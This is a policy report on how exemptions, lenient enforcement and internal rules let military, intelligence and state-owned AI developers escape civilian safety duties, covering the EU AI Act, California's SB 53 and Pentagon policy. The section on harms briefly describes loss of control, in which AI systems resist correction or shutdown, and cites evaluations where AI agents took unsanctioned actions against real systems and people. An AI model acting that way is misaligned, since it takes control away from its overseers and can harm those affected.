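# Exempting state-linked and military AI developers from safety rules

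## Who state-linked AI developers are and how rules can miss them

A state-linked AI developer is a body that builds or adapts artificial intelligence (AI) and either belongs wholly or partly to a state or works under contract for a state's military or intelligence agencies. It can be an army, a physics laboratory, a telephone company or a software contractor. The AI safety laws passed since 2024 mainly address companies that offer AI to the public, and state-linked developers often avoid their effect. Sometimes the law exempts them. In other cases it applies to them on paper, but officials enforce it leniently or the state covers the fine.

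None of this shows by itself that such developers are less safe than companies. An army can impose stricter rules on itself than a parliament would, and a company can ignore rules that apply to it. Evidence is needed to tell whether exemptions make developers less safe, and the answer may differ by type of developer.

### Five kinds of developer

Some military and intelligence agencies build their own AI. The US Army's Combined Arms Command is creating VICTOR, a platform that answers soldiers' questions using Army doctrine and records of past operations. According to the U.S. Army's *US Army Combined Arms Command advances AI-powered knowledge platform, VICTOR* (2026), a first group of soldiers and civilian staff began testing it in August 2026. +972 Magazine's *Israel developing ChatGPT-like tool that weaponizes surveillance of Palestinians* reported that Unit 8200, a cyber warfare unit within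 Israeli military intelligence, was itself training a large language model (the type of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) on millions of intercepted Arabic conversations.

Militaries rarely build their own AI tools. Semafor's *The US Army is developing its own chatbot* (2026) called the Army's chatbot a rare case of the military building AI tools for itself. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) listed 26 examples of AI-enabled military systems, from drones to targeting software. A government or military body was the sole developer of only five, and companies, some of them state-owned, were involved in developing the rest.

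Government laboratories do research for a ministry, often with universities and firms. Argonne National Laboratory, which belongs to the US Department of Energy, leads a programme to build and deploy "self-improving AI models" for science, engineering and energy, according to its *ModCon* page. One of its teams is working on a model for planning and operating the US power grid. Another wants AI to help design, manufacture and operate nuclear reactors with minimal human intervention. A failure in either project could do serious damage, even though neither is military.

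A state-owned enterprise (SOE) is a company that a government owns or controls. China Telecom, a state-owned network operator according to the South China Morning Post, trains its own language models. *TeleChat to Xing4* (2026), the company's technical report on its latest series, describes a model with 285 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. The company trained it on 8,192 Chinese-made Ascend chips. It has also released a smaller model that anyone can download, and is training one with a trillion parameters.

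In the United States, the more common arrangement is for a private contractor to adapt a model it already sells to the public. OpenAI's *Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil* (2026) announced a custom ChatGPT for the Pentagon's AI platform in February. The Pentagon approved it for unclassified work at the end of August, after months of security testing, as Tucker (2026) reported in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*. About three million military and civilian workers can use it, along with a version of xAI's chatbot, Grok, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *The Pentagon is giving 3 million military and civilian workers access to*. In November 2026 the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office became the Super Intelligence Office, after the president ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" for "Artificial Intelligence". The new term may confuse readers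 of official papers, but it covers the same systems as the old statutory definition, as Military AI's *Pentagon Renames Chief AI Office the 'Super Intelligence Office'* (2026) explains.

The loosest tie is a shareholding. DeepSeek, one of China's best-known AI firms, is private, but some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions joined its autumn 2026 funding round, according to The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding*. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) reports that registration records list China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors. China Telecom, which develops AI itself, therefore owns part of a competitor. Such a stake does not normally change what a safety law requires of the firm. Any effect is more likely to come through the officials who enforce the law or through the firm's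 access to state money.

### What civilian safety rules require

Civilian safety rules are the legal duties that AI laws place on developers. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, compared such rules outside the United States and China under four heads: risk assessment, evaluation, prohibitions and incident reporting. The European Union's AI Act and California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the largest models, between them add rules on security, publication and whistleblowers. A developer under a full set of these rules must:

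- assess what serious harm a model could cause, before release and afterwards;
- test the model for dangerous abilities, in some cases with outside testers;
- keep to prohibitions on certain uses or outputs;
- protect the model's weights (another word for its parameters) from theft;
- publish documents on how it manages risk;
- report serious incidents to an authority;
- leave unpunished any employee who reports a danger.

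The duties aim to prevent harms including accidents, loss of control and theft of model weights. Simmons-Edler and colleagues give an example of an accident, or unintended harm, in which a targeting model trained in forests misidentifies vehicles in a desert. Loss of control means that an AI system acts against the wishes of the people running it, or resists correction and shutdown. Testers have already seen mild forms of this. Schwab and colleagues cite the UK's AI Security Institute, a government testing body, which recorded nineteen cases across ten evaluation runs in which AI agents took unsanctioned action against real systems and people. Theft matters because anyone who copies the weights can run the model and try to remove its safeguards.

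The last harm is deliberate misuse by the body operating the system. A company and a regulator can both act as a check on a customer who wants to do harm with a commercial product, but when the operator is a state agency, the authority that would have to stop it belongs to the same government. The Israeli model illustrates the worry, since +972 Magazine warned that it could speed up the incrimination and arrest of the people whose calls the unit had intercepted.

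An exemption harms the public only if the rule it lifts has force, and in many countries the rules have little. Schwab and colleagues found that only 22 per cent of the provisions in the twenty jurisdictions they studied are in binding law. Outside the EU, none of these jurisdictions legally requires companies to evaluate the models they develop. Fewer than a quarter of the risk-assessment provisions require anyone to share the results with a named authority. Where binding rules are this scarce, state-linked and private developers may be almost equally unregulated.

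### Three routes out of the rules

A *statutory exemption* is wording in a law that excludes a body, purpose or activity from the law's duties. An exempt developer can disregard those duties without breaking the law, and inspectors have no power to question it. Anyone can read the exemption, but the rules that apply instead of those duties are not always public.

*Selective enforcement* means applying the same rule less strictly to some offenders than to others for reasons unrelated to the offence. For example, an inspector might hesitate to fine a firm whose chairman outranks him in the government. The practice doesn't appear in the written law, so researchers have to look for it by comparing the penalties that different firms receive for similar offences.

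*Absorption of the penalty by the budget* occurs when a developer pays a fine and the state covers the loss, so the managers who took the risk have little reason to change course. Economists call an organisation's expectation of such help, usually from the state, a soft budget constraint. Sovereign immunity, the doctrine that nobody can sue or fine a state without its consent, can prevent the fine altogether.

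Each kind of developer tends to escape safety rules in a different way. Armies and intelligence agencies rely mostly on exemptions. A state-owned enterprise that sells to the public is usually covered by the same law as its private competitors, so it benefits more from lenient inspectors and generous state funding. A contractor may gain an exemption through its customer, but only for the military version of a product.

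### One model in two settings

Suppose a company trains a language model in a country whose AI law imposes all the duties listed above but exempts military uses. The company releases the model to the public. Some months later, it sells a copy to the defence ministry, which installs it on a classified network and trains it further on secret reports.

The Pentagon uses commercial models both on its classified systems and in unclassified tools such as GenAI.mil, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. It also reportedly plans to train military versions of company models, with the companies' staff seeing the classified data only in rare cases (Engadget, *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models on classified military data*). One tool, the Army's CamoGPT, handles both administrative work and certain classified information,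 according to DefenseScoop (2026).

| Duty | Public release | Copy on the classified network |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | The company assesses the model and updates its findings | The law requires no new assessment after the secret training |
| Testing | The company tests, sometimes with outsiders | The ministry decides whether and how to test; most outsiders lack clearance |
| Prohibited uses | The law and the company's terms bind users | Other laws still apply; the AI law's own bans do not |
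| Security of weights | The company must guard them | The duty lapses, but secrecy rules may demand more |
| Publication | The company publishes its safety documents | The version's very existence may be secret |
| Incident reports | The company reports to a civilian authority | Reports, if any, stay inside the ministry |
| Whistleblowers | Staff can go to the authority | Staff must use channels for secret information |

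The losses are uneven, and protection against theft may well improve. The ministry can also learn something about its copy from the company's original tests, though less as further training changes how the model behaves. That training can create risks that the public version never had. Aalok Mehta, who formerly led AI policy efforts at Google and OpenAI, told reporters cited by Engadget that a model trained on classified data could pass secrets to staff without the right clearance. An assessment of the public model would not cover this risk.

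How a supplier learns of failures also depends on how its model is installed. A company that runs its model as a service may notice some failures itself. EdgeRunner-Camo, a model that EdgeRunner AI tuned on Army data, can run on air-gapped computers (those not connected to outside networks), according to Intelligence Community News' *EdgeRunner and U.S. Army AI2C collaborate*. When a model runs that way, its supplier is likely to hear of a failure only if the Army reports it.

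A contract can restore some of the lost limits if the customer agrees. Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, wanted terms barring certain uses of its AI linked to mass surveillance of US citizens and fully autonomous lethal weapons. The Pentagon refused, arguing that defence software must be available for "all lawful purposes". As Vincent recounts, it then designated the company a supply chain risk, which Anthropic challenged in court. By September 2026 a senior official put the shift of classified work to other suppliers at about 90 per cent. Such a contract term protects the public only while the ministry cannot or does not want to buy elsewhere.

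### Exempting a body and exempting a purpose

The law in the example exempts a *purpose*, military use, so the exemption covers anyone who pursues that purpose, including private contractors. If the law instead exempted a *body*, such as the defence ministry, the exemption would cover everything that organisation does. This would include a chatbot that books appointments at an army hospital, which stays under the civilian rules when only military uses are exempt.

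The EU's AI Act takes the second approach, exempting systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever body uses them. The scope of Section 6603 of the US defence act for 2026 depends instead on the body. The section governs publicly available models in classified environments, but according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 6603*, an entry in a database of AI laws, it does not apply to departments or agencies outside the intelligence community. If an intelligence agency and the Energy Department install identical copies of one model on their classified networks, the section covers only the intelligence agency's copy.

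In August 2026 the U.S. Department of Energy (2026) announced Genesis-Science-1, a science model it is developing with the firm Arcee. The department intends to release the model's weights openly. A law that exempted only defence purposes would not free the department from safety duties for this model, but one that exempted all federal bodies could, even though anyone would be able to download it.

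Exemptions based on purpose are hard to apply to dual-use systems, which serve both civilian and military ends. Somebody has to decide when the exempt use begins, and often the only people with enough information to do so are those who would benefit from the exemption.

### What takes the place of the missing rules

Most military and intelligence agencies have internal rules, meaning safety rules that a government body sets for itself and can change or waive without a new law. GovCIO Media's *NGA Goes Big on Data Labeling Amid AI Development* reported that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite imagery for the US government, created a pilot scheme to accredit its own AI models against a common standard. In May 2026 the agency was also finalising a framework for its use of AI, which its director called a "blueprint for becoming an AI first organization",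 according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'blueprint' coming soon to NGA to help 'operationalize' GEOINT* (2026). The phrase suggests that the framework is as much about adopting AI as about using it cautiously.

Sensible internal rules can still fail to be kept up. US intelligence agencies have interim guidance on foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that other tools build on. Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, judges the guidance "largely sound". For example, it applies existing privacy rules when an agency trains a model on data those rules cover, such as information about US persons. The guidance also includes a commitment to revisit its conclusions every six months, but Feldman notes that no revision has appeared publicly. The agencies may have carried out the reviews in secret or not at all, and outsiders have no way to tell and no authority to complain to.

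Under civilian rules, that check would fall to an outside regulator, meaning an inspector or enforcement agency that does not answer to the body it inspects. Such a regulator is hard to find for classified models, because most people with the clearance and skill to examine them work for the agencies that use them. *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports that the US National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, has a key role in the government's voluntary programme for testing companies' models. The NSA may be a capable tester, but it is part of the Pentagon, so it is not an outside regulator for the Pentagon's own systems.

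The question is therefore whether internal rules make up for the outside supervision that an exemption removes. If they do, exempt bodies should have no more accidents, leaks and abuses than comparable supervised bodies.

AI itself offers little material for that comparison. Schwab and colleagues left defence out of their survey because exemptions recur across their twenty jurisdictions, the rules that apply instead are often unpublished, and outsiders cannot tell an unpublished rule from a missing one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues write that no binding standards govern how militaries design, validate or deploy AI, but because so much stays secret, it is safer to read this as a finding about published standards. Incident records are incomplete for the same reason, and most of the systems are only a few years old.

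Other industries have the records that AI lacks. For decades, inspectors have visited public and private power stations, waterworks and factories under the same pollution and safety laws and recorded the violations, fines and deaths. Governments have also released some files on nuclear weapons plants and military laboratories that once supervised themselves. These records can show how state bodies behave with and without an outside regulator. They are an imperfect guide to AI because a model's dangerous ability may stay hidden until somebody tests for it, whereas an inspector can measure what comes out of a chimney. The worst harms that AI laws aim to prevent are also too rare to count.

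## Exemptions in European law and in national AI acts

The European Union's AI Act has applied in stages since February 2025, and it covers public bodies unless an exemption applies. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, gives the current wording. Most duties fall on the "provider", who develops a system and sells it or puts it to use. Some fall on the "deployer", who uses a system professionally. Either can be a private person, a company or a "public authority, agency or other body". A ministry that builds its own software to detect benefit fraud is therefore a provider. So is a state-owned telephone company that sells a chatbot, since the Act has no exemption for state ownership. Article 2(3) exempts most of what armies and intelligence agencies do with AI, but not the agencies themselves.

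### The wording of Article 2(3)

Under the article's opening words, the Act does not apply to "areas outside the scope of Union law". This limit would exist without those words, because the EU can legislate only where its member states have given it the power by treaty. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the EU based the Act on its power to regulate the internal market and, for some of the rules on police, on a data protection power.

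The next clause protects "the competences of the Member States concerning national security". A competence is a legal power to act, and the Treaty on European Union makes national security the sole responsibility of each state. The protection applies whatever type of body does the work, including a company that a government hires to run a surveillance system for its intelligence service.

Most military AI falls under a separate paragraph. It removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as somebody sells them, puts them into service or uses them, with or without modification, "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". It applies "regardless of the type of entity carrying out those activities". Several of these phrases change who benefits:

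- "In so far" makes the exemption divisible. One program can be exempt when an army uses it and regulated when a hospital does.
- "With or without modification" brings in ordinary commercial products, so an army does not have to commission a special version.
- "Exclusively" narrows the exemption. A supplier who offers one system to both spies and police must comply with the Act.
- "Regardless of the type of entity" lets contractors benefit as well as armies.

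The Act normally applies to a provider outside the EU if someone inside the EU uses its system's output. Under the article's last paragraph, however, a European army could send drone footage to a targeting program hosted in the United States and act on the results, and neither the army nor the program's provider would have duties under the Act.

The exclusive-use paragraph mentions only AI systems, although the Act has separate duties for the general-purpose AI models that many of them are built on. The research exemptions mention both systems and models. Read literally, the exclusive-use paragraph would not exempt a company that sold a bare model only to armies. The company could still argue that regulating the sale would interfere with a member state's power over national security, and the wording doesn't settle whether it would be exempt.

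The AI Act's research exemptions are open to companies but are more useful to government laboratories. Article 2(6) exempts systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development that takes place before a product reaches the market or enters service. A company loses the exemption when it starts selling, but a state laboratory may never sell anything and could keep a powerful model in research indefinitely. Article 2(8) does not cover tests in real-world conditions. In the European Commission's example, a city that tries out facial recognition on volunteers at a carnival must follow the Act.

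### The reasons, and the rule for later civilian use

EU laws begin with recitals, numbered paragraphs that explain the binding articles. In Recital 24 of the EU AI Act, lawmakers defended the military exemption by citing the EU treaty's division of powers. They also argued that public international law was "the more appropriate legal framework" for AI used in lethal force and other military activities. They defended the national security exemption by citing member states' sole responsibility for that area, the "specific nature and operational needs" of the work, and the national rules that already apply to it.

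Both arguments depend on other rules covering the exempted systems, and how well those rules do so varies by country. Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, describe a 2017 Dutch intelligence law that requires the main civilian service to use accurate and complete data and trustworthy algorithmic models. These duties may match the AI Act's requirements on human oversight and accuracy, in which case the exemption removes little protection in the Netherlands. Constantino and van der Linden are less confident about member states whose intelligence units have faced challenges over questionable practices. The Act leaves those states free to develop security AI under legal and ethical standards of their own choosing.

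Recital 24 also applies the Act to military or security systems used "temporarily or permanently" for other purposes. The body making the new use must ensure that the system complies and, according to the European Commission, must check this beforehand. The rule closes a loophole, but it puts the burden on a body that may know little about how the system works. The developer had no duty under the Act to document the system or assess its risks, and may be unwilling or legally unable to share what it knows. Constantino and van der Linden ask what would guarantee compliance in such a case, which the recital does not specify.

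When an army takes over a civilian product for military purposes, nobody has to do anything for that use to fall outside the Act. The product itself can still be covered.

### Three cases

Suppose a company writes software that picks out vehicles in drone footage and sells it only to European armies. Neither the company nor the armies have any duties under the Act. If a police force later borrows the software to follow suspects' cars, the police must make it comply. Constantino and van der Linden expect that a converted military system would probably count as "high-risk", the Act's category for permitted uses that could seriously harm health, safety or rights. High-risk systems must meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight, and carry the CE mark, which shows conformity with EU rules.

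A company that offers the same general-purpose model to the public and to a defence ministry must meet the Act's duties for such models because it has put this one on the civilian market, but the ministry can use its copy for military purposes without regard to the Act. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024) suggests that such sales could make the exemption less important than it looks. Security agencies often lack the money and skill to build AI without industry, and suppliers may find it unprofitable to maintain a separate version that does not comply with the Act. This argument is plausible for products that agencies buy and use unchanged, but it is weaker where a ministry retrains its copy on secret data, and it does not apply to models that agencies build themselves.

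A police force might want cameras that recognise faces as people walk through a railway station. The Act bans the police from using such live identification in public places, except to find victims of certain crimes, prevent attacks or locate suspects in serious cases. Even then, the force must register the system and have a national law that permits the use, an assessment of the effects on fundamental rights, and prior approval from a court or an independent authority. None of these conditions applies if an intelligence agency runs the same cameras to gather intelligence on threats to the state.

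The police therefore have a reason to call their project a national security operation. The European Commission considers this label irrelevant, because preventing and investigating crime is law enforcement, which the Act covers. It applies the same rule to EU bodies, so it considers Europol, the EU's police agency, and Frontex, its border agency, covered too. But the Commission's guidelines are not binding. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, so much depends on how it distinguishes national security from ordinary public security.

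### Where national security ends

In the leading case, *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), the Court examined national rules that made telecommunications companies keep customers' telephone and internet records for security purposes. It defined national security as the protection of "the essential functions of the State and the fundamental interests of society". This includes preventing and punishing activities that could seriously destabilise a country, such as terrorism. Under other judgments, road safety and the organisation of the courts are not part of national security.

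EU law defines public security and national security very similarly. Verfassungsblog notes that both definitions refer to serious threats to society's fundamental interests. The Court distinguished the two concepts by the nature and gravity of the threat and by how specific the circumstances are. Verfassungsblog interprets this as a difference of time, in that a threat to national security is severe and either present or foreseeable, while the risk of crime and disorder that public security covers is general and permanent.

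This test suits a judge looking back at a particular surveillance order. It is much harder to apply to AI, because a supplier has to know whether the Act covers a system before selling it, when there may be no particular threat to assess. Terrorism adds to the difficulty, because the Court uses it as an example of a threat to national security, while the Act lists terrorist attacks among the exceptions to its ban on live facial recognition by police. A counter-terrorism unit could therefore defend classifying the same cameras as either national security or policing. In many countries, police and intelligence officers also work together on terrorism cases and share tools.

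A second dispute concerns private companies. According to Verfassungsblog, the Court held in *La Quadrature du Net* that the national security exception covers only what governments do themselves. When a state orders companies to act in a field that EU law regulates, EU law applies. Article 2(3), by contrast, covers private contractors as fully as intelligence agencies. Verfassungsblog says this arguably contradicts the Court's case law, which ranks above the Act, and that a future ruling could narrow the exemption. Constantino and van der Linden conclude from the same judgment that the treaty did not oblige lawmakers to exempt national security at all.

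One weakness in Verfassungsblog's argument is that the Court was stopping governments from escaping EU laws that already applied to them, whereas here the EU's own lawmakers chose to write a narrower law. The Court's statement that a security purpose "cannot render EU law inapplicable" does not obviously forbid that. Constantino and van der Linden's conclusion avoids this problem. Lawmakers could have covered at least some security uses, so the exemption reflects a political choice as well as a legal limit.

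Member states had wanted such a choice for some time. Verfassungsblog traces almost the same wording to a position the states took in 2021 on a proposed privacy law, after they had lost in court. Police forces lobbied too, though mainly over the rules for law enforcement. *Automating Authority*, a report by Statewatch, which campaigns against the expansion of police powers, quotes an internal document from an informal network of senior officers. The network credited its lobbying with "important changes" in the governments' position on the Act, including exceptions for law enforcement.

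A system exempt from the AI Act may still come under data protection law. The EU's data protection laws also exempt national security, but the Court's narrower reading applies to them. If an agency's system runs on records that a telephone company or a police force collected, EU law can still govern how those records are handled. These laws protect the people whose data is used. They do not require anyone to test what the system can do, secure its weights or report its failures, so they replace only a small part of what the AI Act exemption removes.

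### Fines and deadlines for public bodies

Public bodies that remain under the EU AI Act may still be treated more leniently than companies. Under Article 99(8), each member state decides "to what extent administrative fines may be imposed on public authorities and bodies". A state could apparently choose to impose little or no fine, so a police force in one country could be fined heavily for a violation that brings no fine in a neighbouring country. The article does not specify whether a state-owned company counts as a public body, so national laws may differ on that too.

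Article 100 of the EU AI Act caps the fine on an EU institution for using a prohibited kind of AI at €1.5 million. A company can be fined up to €35 million or 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for the same violation. Regulators can also issue warnings and order a system's withdrawal. Such orders may matter more to a public body than a fine, which only moves money from one public account to another.

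The regulator may also be close to the body it regulates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, is a set of amendments in force since 27 July 2026. It gave the European Commission's AI Office sole charge of many systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, but not of systems that police and border authorities provide. National regulators supervise those, so if a state's police break the rules, that state investigates them.

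The deadlines are less favourable to government than they first appear. The Omnibus postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for listed uses, such as law enforcement and recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Systems already in use before those dates are treated as follows:

| System in use before the duties begin | When it must comply |
|---|---|
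| High-risk system for private users | Only if its design changes significantly after the duties begin |
| High-risk system intended for public authorities | By 2 August 2030, or earlier if its design changes significantly |

An old system in a private company can thus stay outside the high-risk rules indefinitely, while a comparable one in a public authority must comply by August 2030. If the police in the earlier example adopt their targeting software before December 2027 and do not change its design, they seem to have until August 2030 to make it comply. The Act's prohibitions apply to old systems too, with no such transition period.

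According to Statewatch, one of the Act's loopholes exempts the EU's own large databases for policing and migration until 2030. The agency that runs them is building tools to profile travellers by algorithm, so the exemption covers systems that will affect millions of people.

These reliefs affect fewer systems than the size of government might suggest, because the AI Act imposes few duties on much of what public bodies automate, such as most of a ministry's office software. *The AI Act from the perspective of administrative law* concludes that the Act's obligations will apply to only a very small part of the automated systems that public authorities use.

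### The European exemptions compared

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, opened a convention on AI for signature in September 2024. Schwab and colleagues describe it as the only binding international treaty on the subject. It too exempts national security, but according to Verfassungsblog it restates governments' existing duties to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The convention's official commentary refers to treaties such as the European Convention on Human Rights, which has no general exemption for national security.

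Constantino and van der Linden report that one earlier draft let each country choose for itself and another, from December 2023, exempted only systems protecting "essential" national security interests. The narrower wording would have led to disputes over what is essential, but it would have given critics a standard to cite.

| Exemption | What it exempts | Body or purpose | Duty imposed instead |
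|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 2(3), state powers | "competences of the Member States concerning national security" | Purpose | None in the Act |
| AI Act, Article 2(3), exclusive use | Systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes" | Purpose | None in the Act; the recital refers to international law and national rules |
| AI Act, Article 2(4) | "public authorities in a third country" and international organisations | Body, when it cooperates with the EU on policing or justice | "Adequate safeguards" for fundamental rights |
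| AI Act, Article 2(6) | Systems and models "for the sole purpose of scientific research and development" | Purpose | None in the Act |
| Council of Europe convention | Activities for national security | Purpose | Existing international duties, including on human rights |

Under Article 2(4), a foreign police agency that uses AI while cooperating with a European force is exempt only if its country provides adequate safeguards for people's rights, and European regulators must assess whether it does. Lawmakers attached no comparable condition to the military and national security exemption, so a member state can use it even if it has no rules for military AI. They could have exempted armies from the Act's detailed procedures and still required each state to have published rules of its own, or an independent inspector with the necessary clearance.

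### Exemptions outside Europe

Schwab and colleagues noted in their August 2026 survey that similar exemptions recur across the twenty jurisdictions, but they did not count them or compare their wording. The survey is therefore good evidence that the EU is not unusual, but it does not show which countries exempt whole agencies, which exempt only military uses, or which require something in return. Any such requirements are particularly hard to establish because defence rules are often unpublished.

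Schwab and colleagues' survey found that only the EU and South Korea have laws in force that require AI providers across the whole economy to assess the risks of general-purpose models. South Korea's duties come from a framework act of 2025 and a decree of 2026. In Brazil, Chile, Kenya and Nigeria, comparable duties appear only in bills that have not passed, so an exemption in one of those bills would not yet release an army from any duty. It could matter later, because passing the bill would create the duties and exempt the army from them at the same time.

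Schwab and colleagues found that 46 per cent of the risk-assessment provisions in the survey give the task to a public authority rather than to a company or another body it regulates. None of these provisions requires the authority to act before a model's release. A state body can also publish binding rules for itself, as Brazil's judiciary has done. A 2025 resolution of its National Council of Justice imposes duties on courts that adopt AI, including a duty to assess risk. Courts have fewer secrets than armies, but the resolution shows that a public body can disclose the rules it must follow without disclosing every system it uses.

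Removing the exemptions would not by itself put armies under an effective outside regulator, because almost all the bodies that evaluate AI in the twenty jurisdictions lack the power to act on what they find, even when the developer is an ordinary company.

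## The United States: state law, federal policy and the Pentagon's own rules

The United States has no general federal law on AI safety, so its armed forces and intelligence agencies have never needed an exemption like Europe's. Binding safety duties for developers come mainly from the states, which have little power over federal bodies. Federal agencies work mostly under internal rules, and in 2026 the president and the defence secretary rewrote many of the ones for military and intelligence AI. Congress has written a few requirements into law, so neither man can waive them.

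### California's law and federal activity

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, places duties on any "person" who trains a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish a short report with each new model they release, tell the state's Office of Emergency Services about critical safety incidents within 15 days, and leave staff free to report serious dangers. Developers that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk, summarise their risk assessments for the public, and regularly send the Office a summary of the risks from models they use internally.

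A government laboratory is funded by a budget rather than sales, so it would normally avoid SB 53's heavier duties however powerful its models were. The law is less clear about laboratories that private firms run for the government, such as Lawrence Livermore in California, which designs nuclear weapons. SB 53 does not define revenue, so it is unclear whether the Energy Department's payments to the firm that runs Livermore would count. The law has no exemption for state-owned companies such as China Telecom, which earns far more than $500 million from its customers, although California might struggle to collect a penalty from a company in China.

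The law does not cover most small military contractors. A firm that adapts another developer's model seems to be covered only if the firm's own training uses 10^26 operations, and tuning a model on Army records would rarely take close to that many.

The law makes several concessions to the federal government. Developers may redact their published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, and the law does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body. Its definition of catastrophic risk also excludes any risk from "lawful activity of the federal government". The definition otherwise covers any foreseeable risk that a model will contribute materially to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert help with a chemical,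 biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

This wording exempts an activity rather than an organization, so it helps companies as well as agencies. If the Pentagon lawfully uses a company's model to mount a cyberattack that no human supervises, the company can leave that danger out of its published assessments. The exemption does not cover unlawful federal activity, but a company is in a poor position to judge whether a classified operation is lawful. It is also unclear whether the exemption applies when a model escapes control during a lawful operation, since the danger then comes from the model as much as from the government.

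The duty to report incidents is wider. It covers any loss of control that causes death or injury, even during lawful federal activity. A contractor could therefore have to report an accident on a military network to California, if it learned of the accident and neither secrecy law nor its federal contract forbade the report.

California had little room to go further. Federal law is supreme under the US Constitution, and the courts have concluded that a state cannot regulate the federal government's own operations unless Congress clearly permits it. In *Hancock v. Train* (1976), the Supreme Court held that Kentucky could not require army bases and other federal sites to obtain its air pollution permits. Congress then changed the law so that federal sites had to comply, but it has given the states no such power over AI. States have more freedom to regulate private contractors, but a state rule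 that obstructed a contractor's work for the Pentagon would probably fail too.

The same limit applies to New York, which has also enacted reporting requirements for frontier developers (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). Its law, the RAISE Act, cannot cover a federal agency, however it defines a developer. Congress could cover federal agencies, but it would have to do so explicitly. Federal courts presume that the word "person" in a statute does not include the government, so a federal bill that copied California's wording might not cover the agencies either.

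Congress might instead remove the state duties. Basumallik and colleagues report that lawmakers dropped a plan to override state AI laws shortly before passing the defence act for fiscal 2026, and that they might try again in the next one. Depending on its wording, such a measure could free military contractors from California's current duties on models they sell to the public.

### The framework of 2024

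In October 2024 President Biden issued National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), which applied mainly to the government rather than to companies, according to AGORA's *National Security Memorandum on AI*. An accompanying framework banned national security agencies from using AI to track people solely for exercising their constitutional rights, and from taking humans out of the decision to launch nuclear weapons.

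The framework allowed other uses subject to conditions. Before an agency used AI for a "high-impact" purpose, such as using biometric data to identify people before a military strike, it had to assess the risks and test the system in realistic circumstances. Trained people then had to oversee it. These conditions resembled the civilian duties of risk assessment and testing, but no outside regulator enforced them, and an agency's own chief AI officer could waive them. The president could also withdraw the whole framework unilaterally, as President Trump did in June 2026.

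### The Pentagon's strategy of January 2026

The Pentagon had changed direction five months earlier, while NSM-25 was still in force. On 9 January 2026 Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. He told the armed forces to become "AI-first" and started seven pace-setting projects. One is to develop AI agents for managing battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". A kill chain is the series of steps from finding a target to striking it.

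Hegseth also wanted the military to have companies' newest models within 30 days of their public release. That leaves little time for testing, but the Pentagon's custom ChatGPT still went through months of security tests.

Hegseth ordered the creation of a "Barrier Removal Board" that meets monthly and can "waive non-statutory requirements", meaning any rules that Congress has not put into law. This authority appears to cover most of the Pentagon's internal rules on AI. The under secretary for research and engineering is responsible for setting up the board, so the official in charge of developing new technology is also in charge of removing the rules that delay it. The strategy does not require the board to publish its waivers or report them to Congress.

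Hegseth's instructions on testing are ambiguous. He called for an end to "blockers to" data sharing, permission to run software on military networks, and "test and evaluation and certification", among other things. He may have wanted to speed up testing by removing obstacles to it. But the list ends with "other policies that inhibit rapid experimentation and fielding", which suggests that he saw testing itself as an obstacle. Testers would feel pressure to finish sooner under either reading, but only the second would encourage officials to skip tests.

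Hegseth also wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". In AI research, alignment means making a system pursue the goals its developers intend. If he meant that, he was accepting a known safety risk in exchange for speed. But the strategy doesn't define the term, and the surrounding passage is about how quickly the department learns and adopts AI, so he may have meant disagreement between offices. Basumallik and colleagues conclude that the strategy "seemingly prized speed above all else".

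The measurements Hegseth ordered support their view. Officials must track how fast the seven projects deploy AI, how much people use AI systems and what those systems contribute to missions. Future funding depends mainly on use and contribution. He ordered no comparable count of accidents or near misses, so a manager who delays a system to investigate a fault will look worse on these measures than one who ignores it.

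Two further orders weakened the limits that suppliers and earlier officials had set. Hegseth gave his staff 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into contracts for AI services, the demand behind the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic. He also told the department's AI office to bring all existing AI guidance into line with the strategy. Liang (2026), in *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, inferred from the contract order that the department would reconsider its earlier restraints.

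### NSPM-11 and the rules due to replace the old ones

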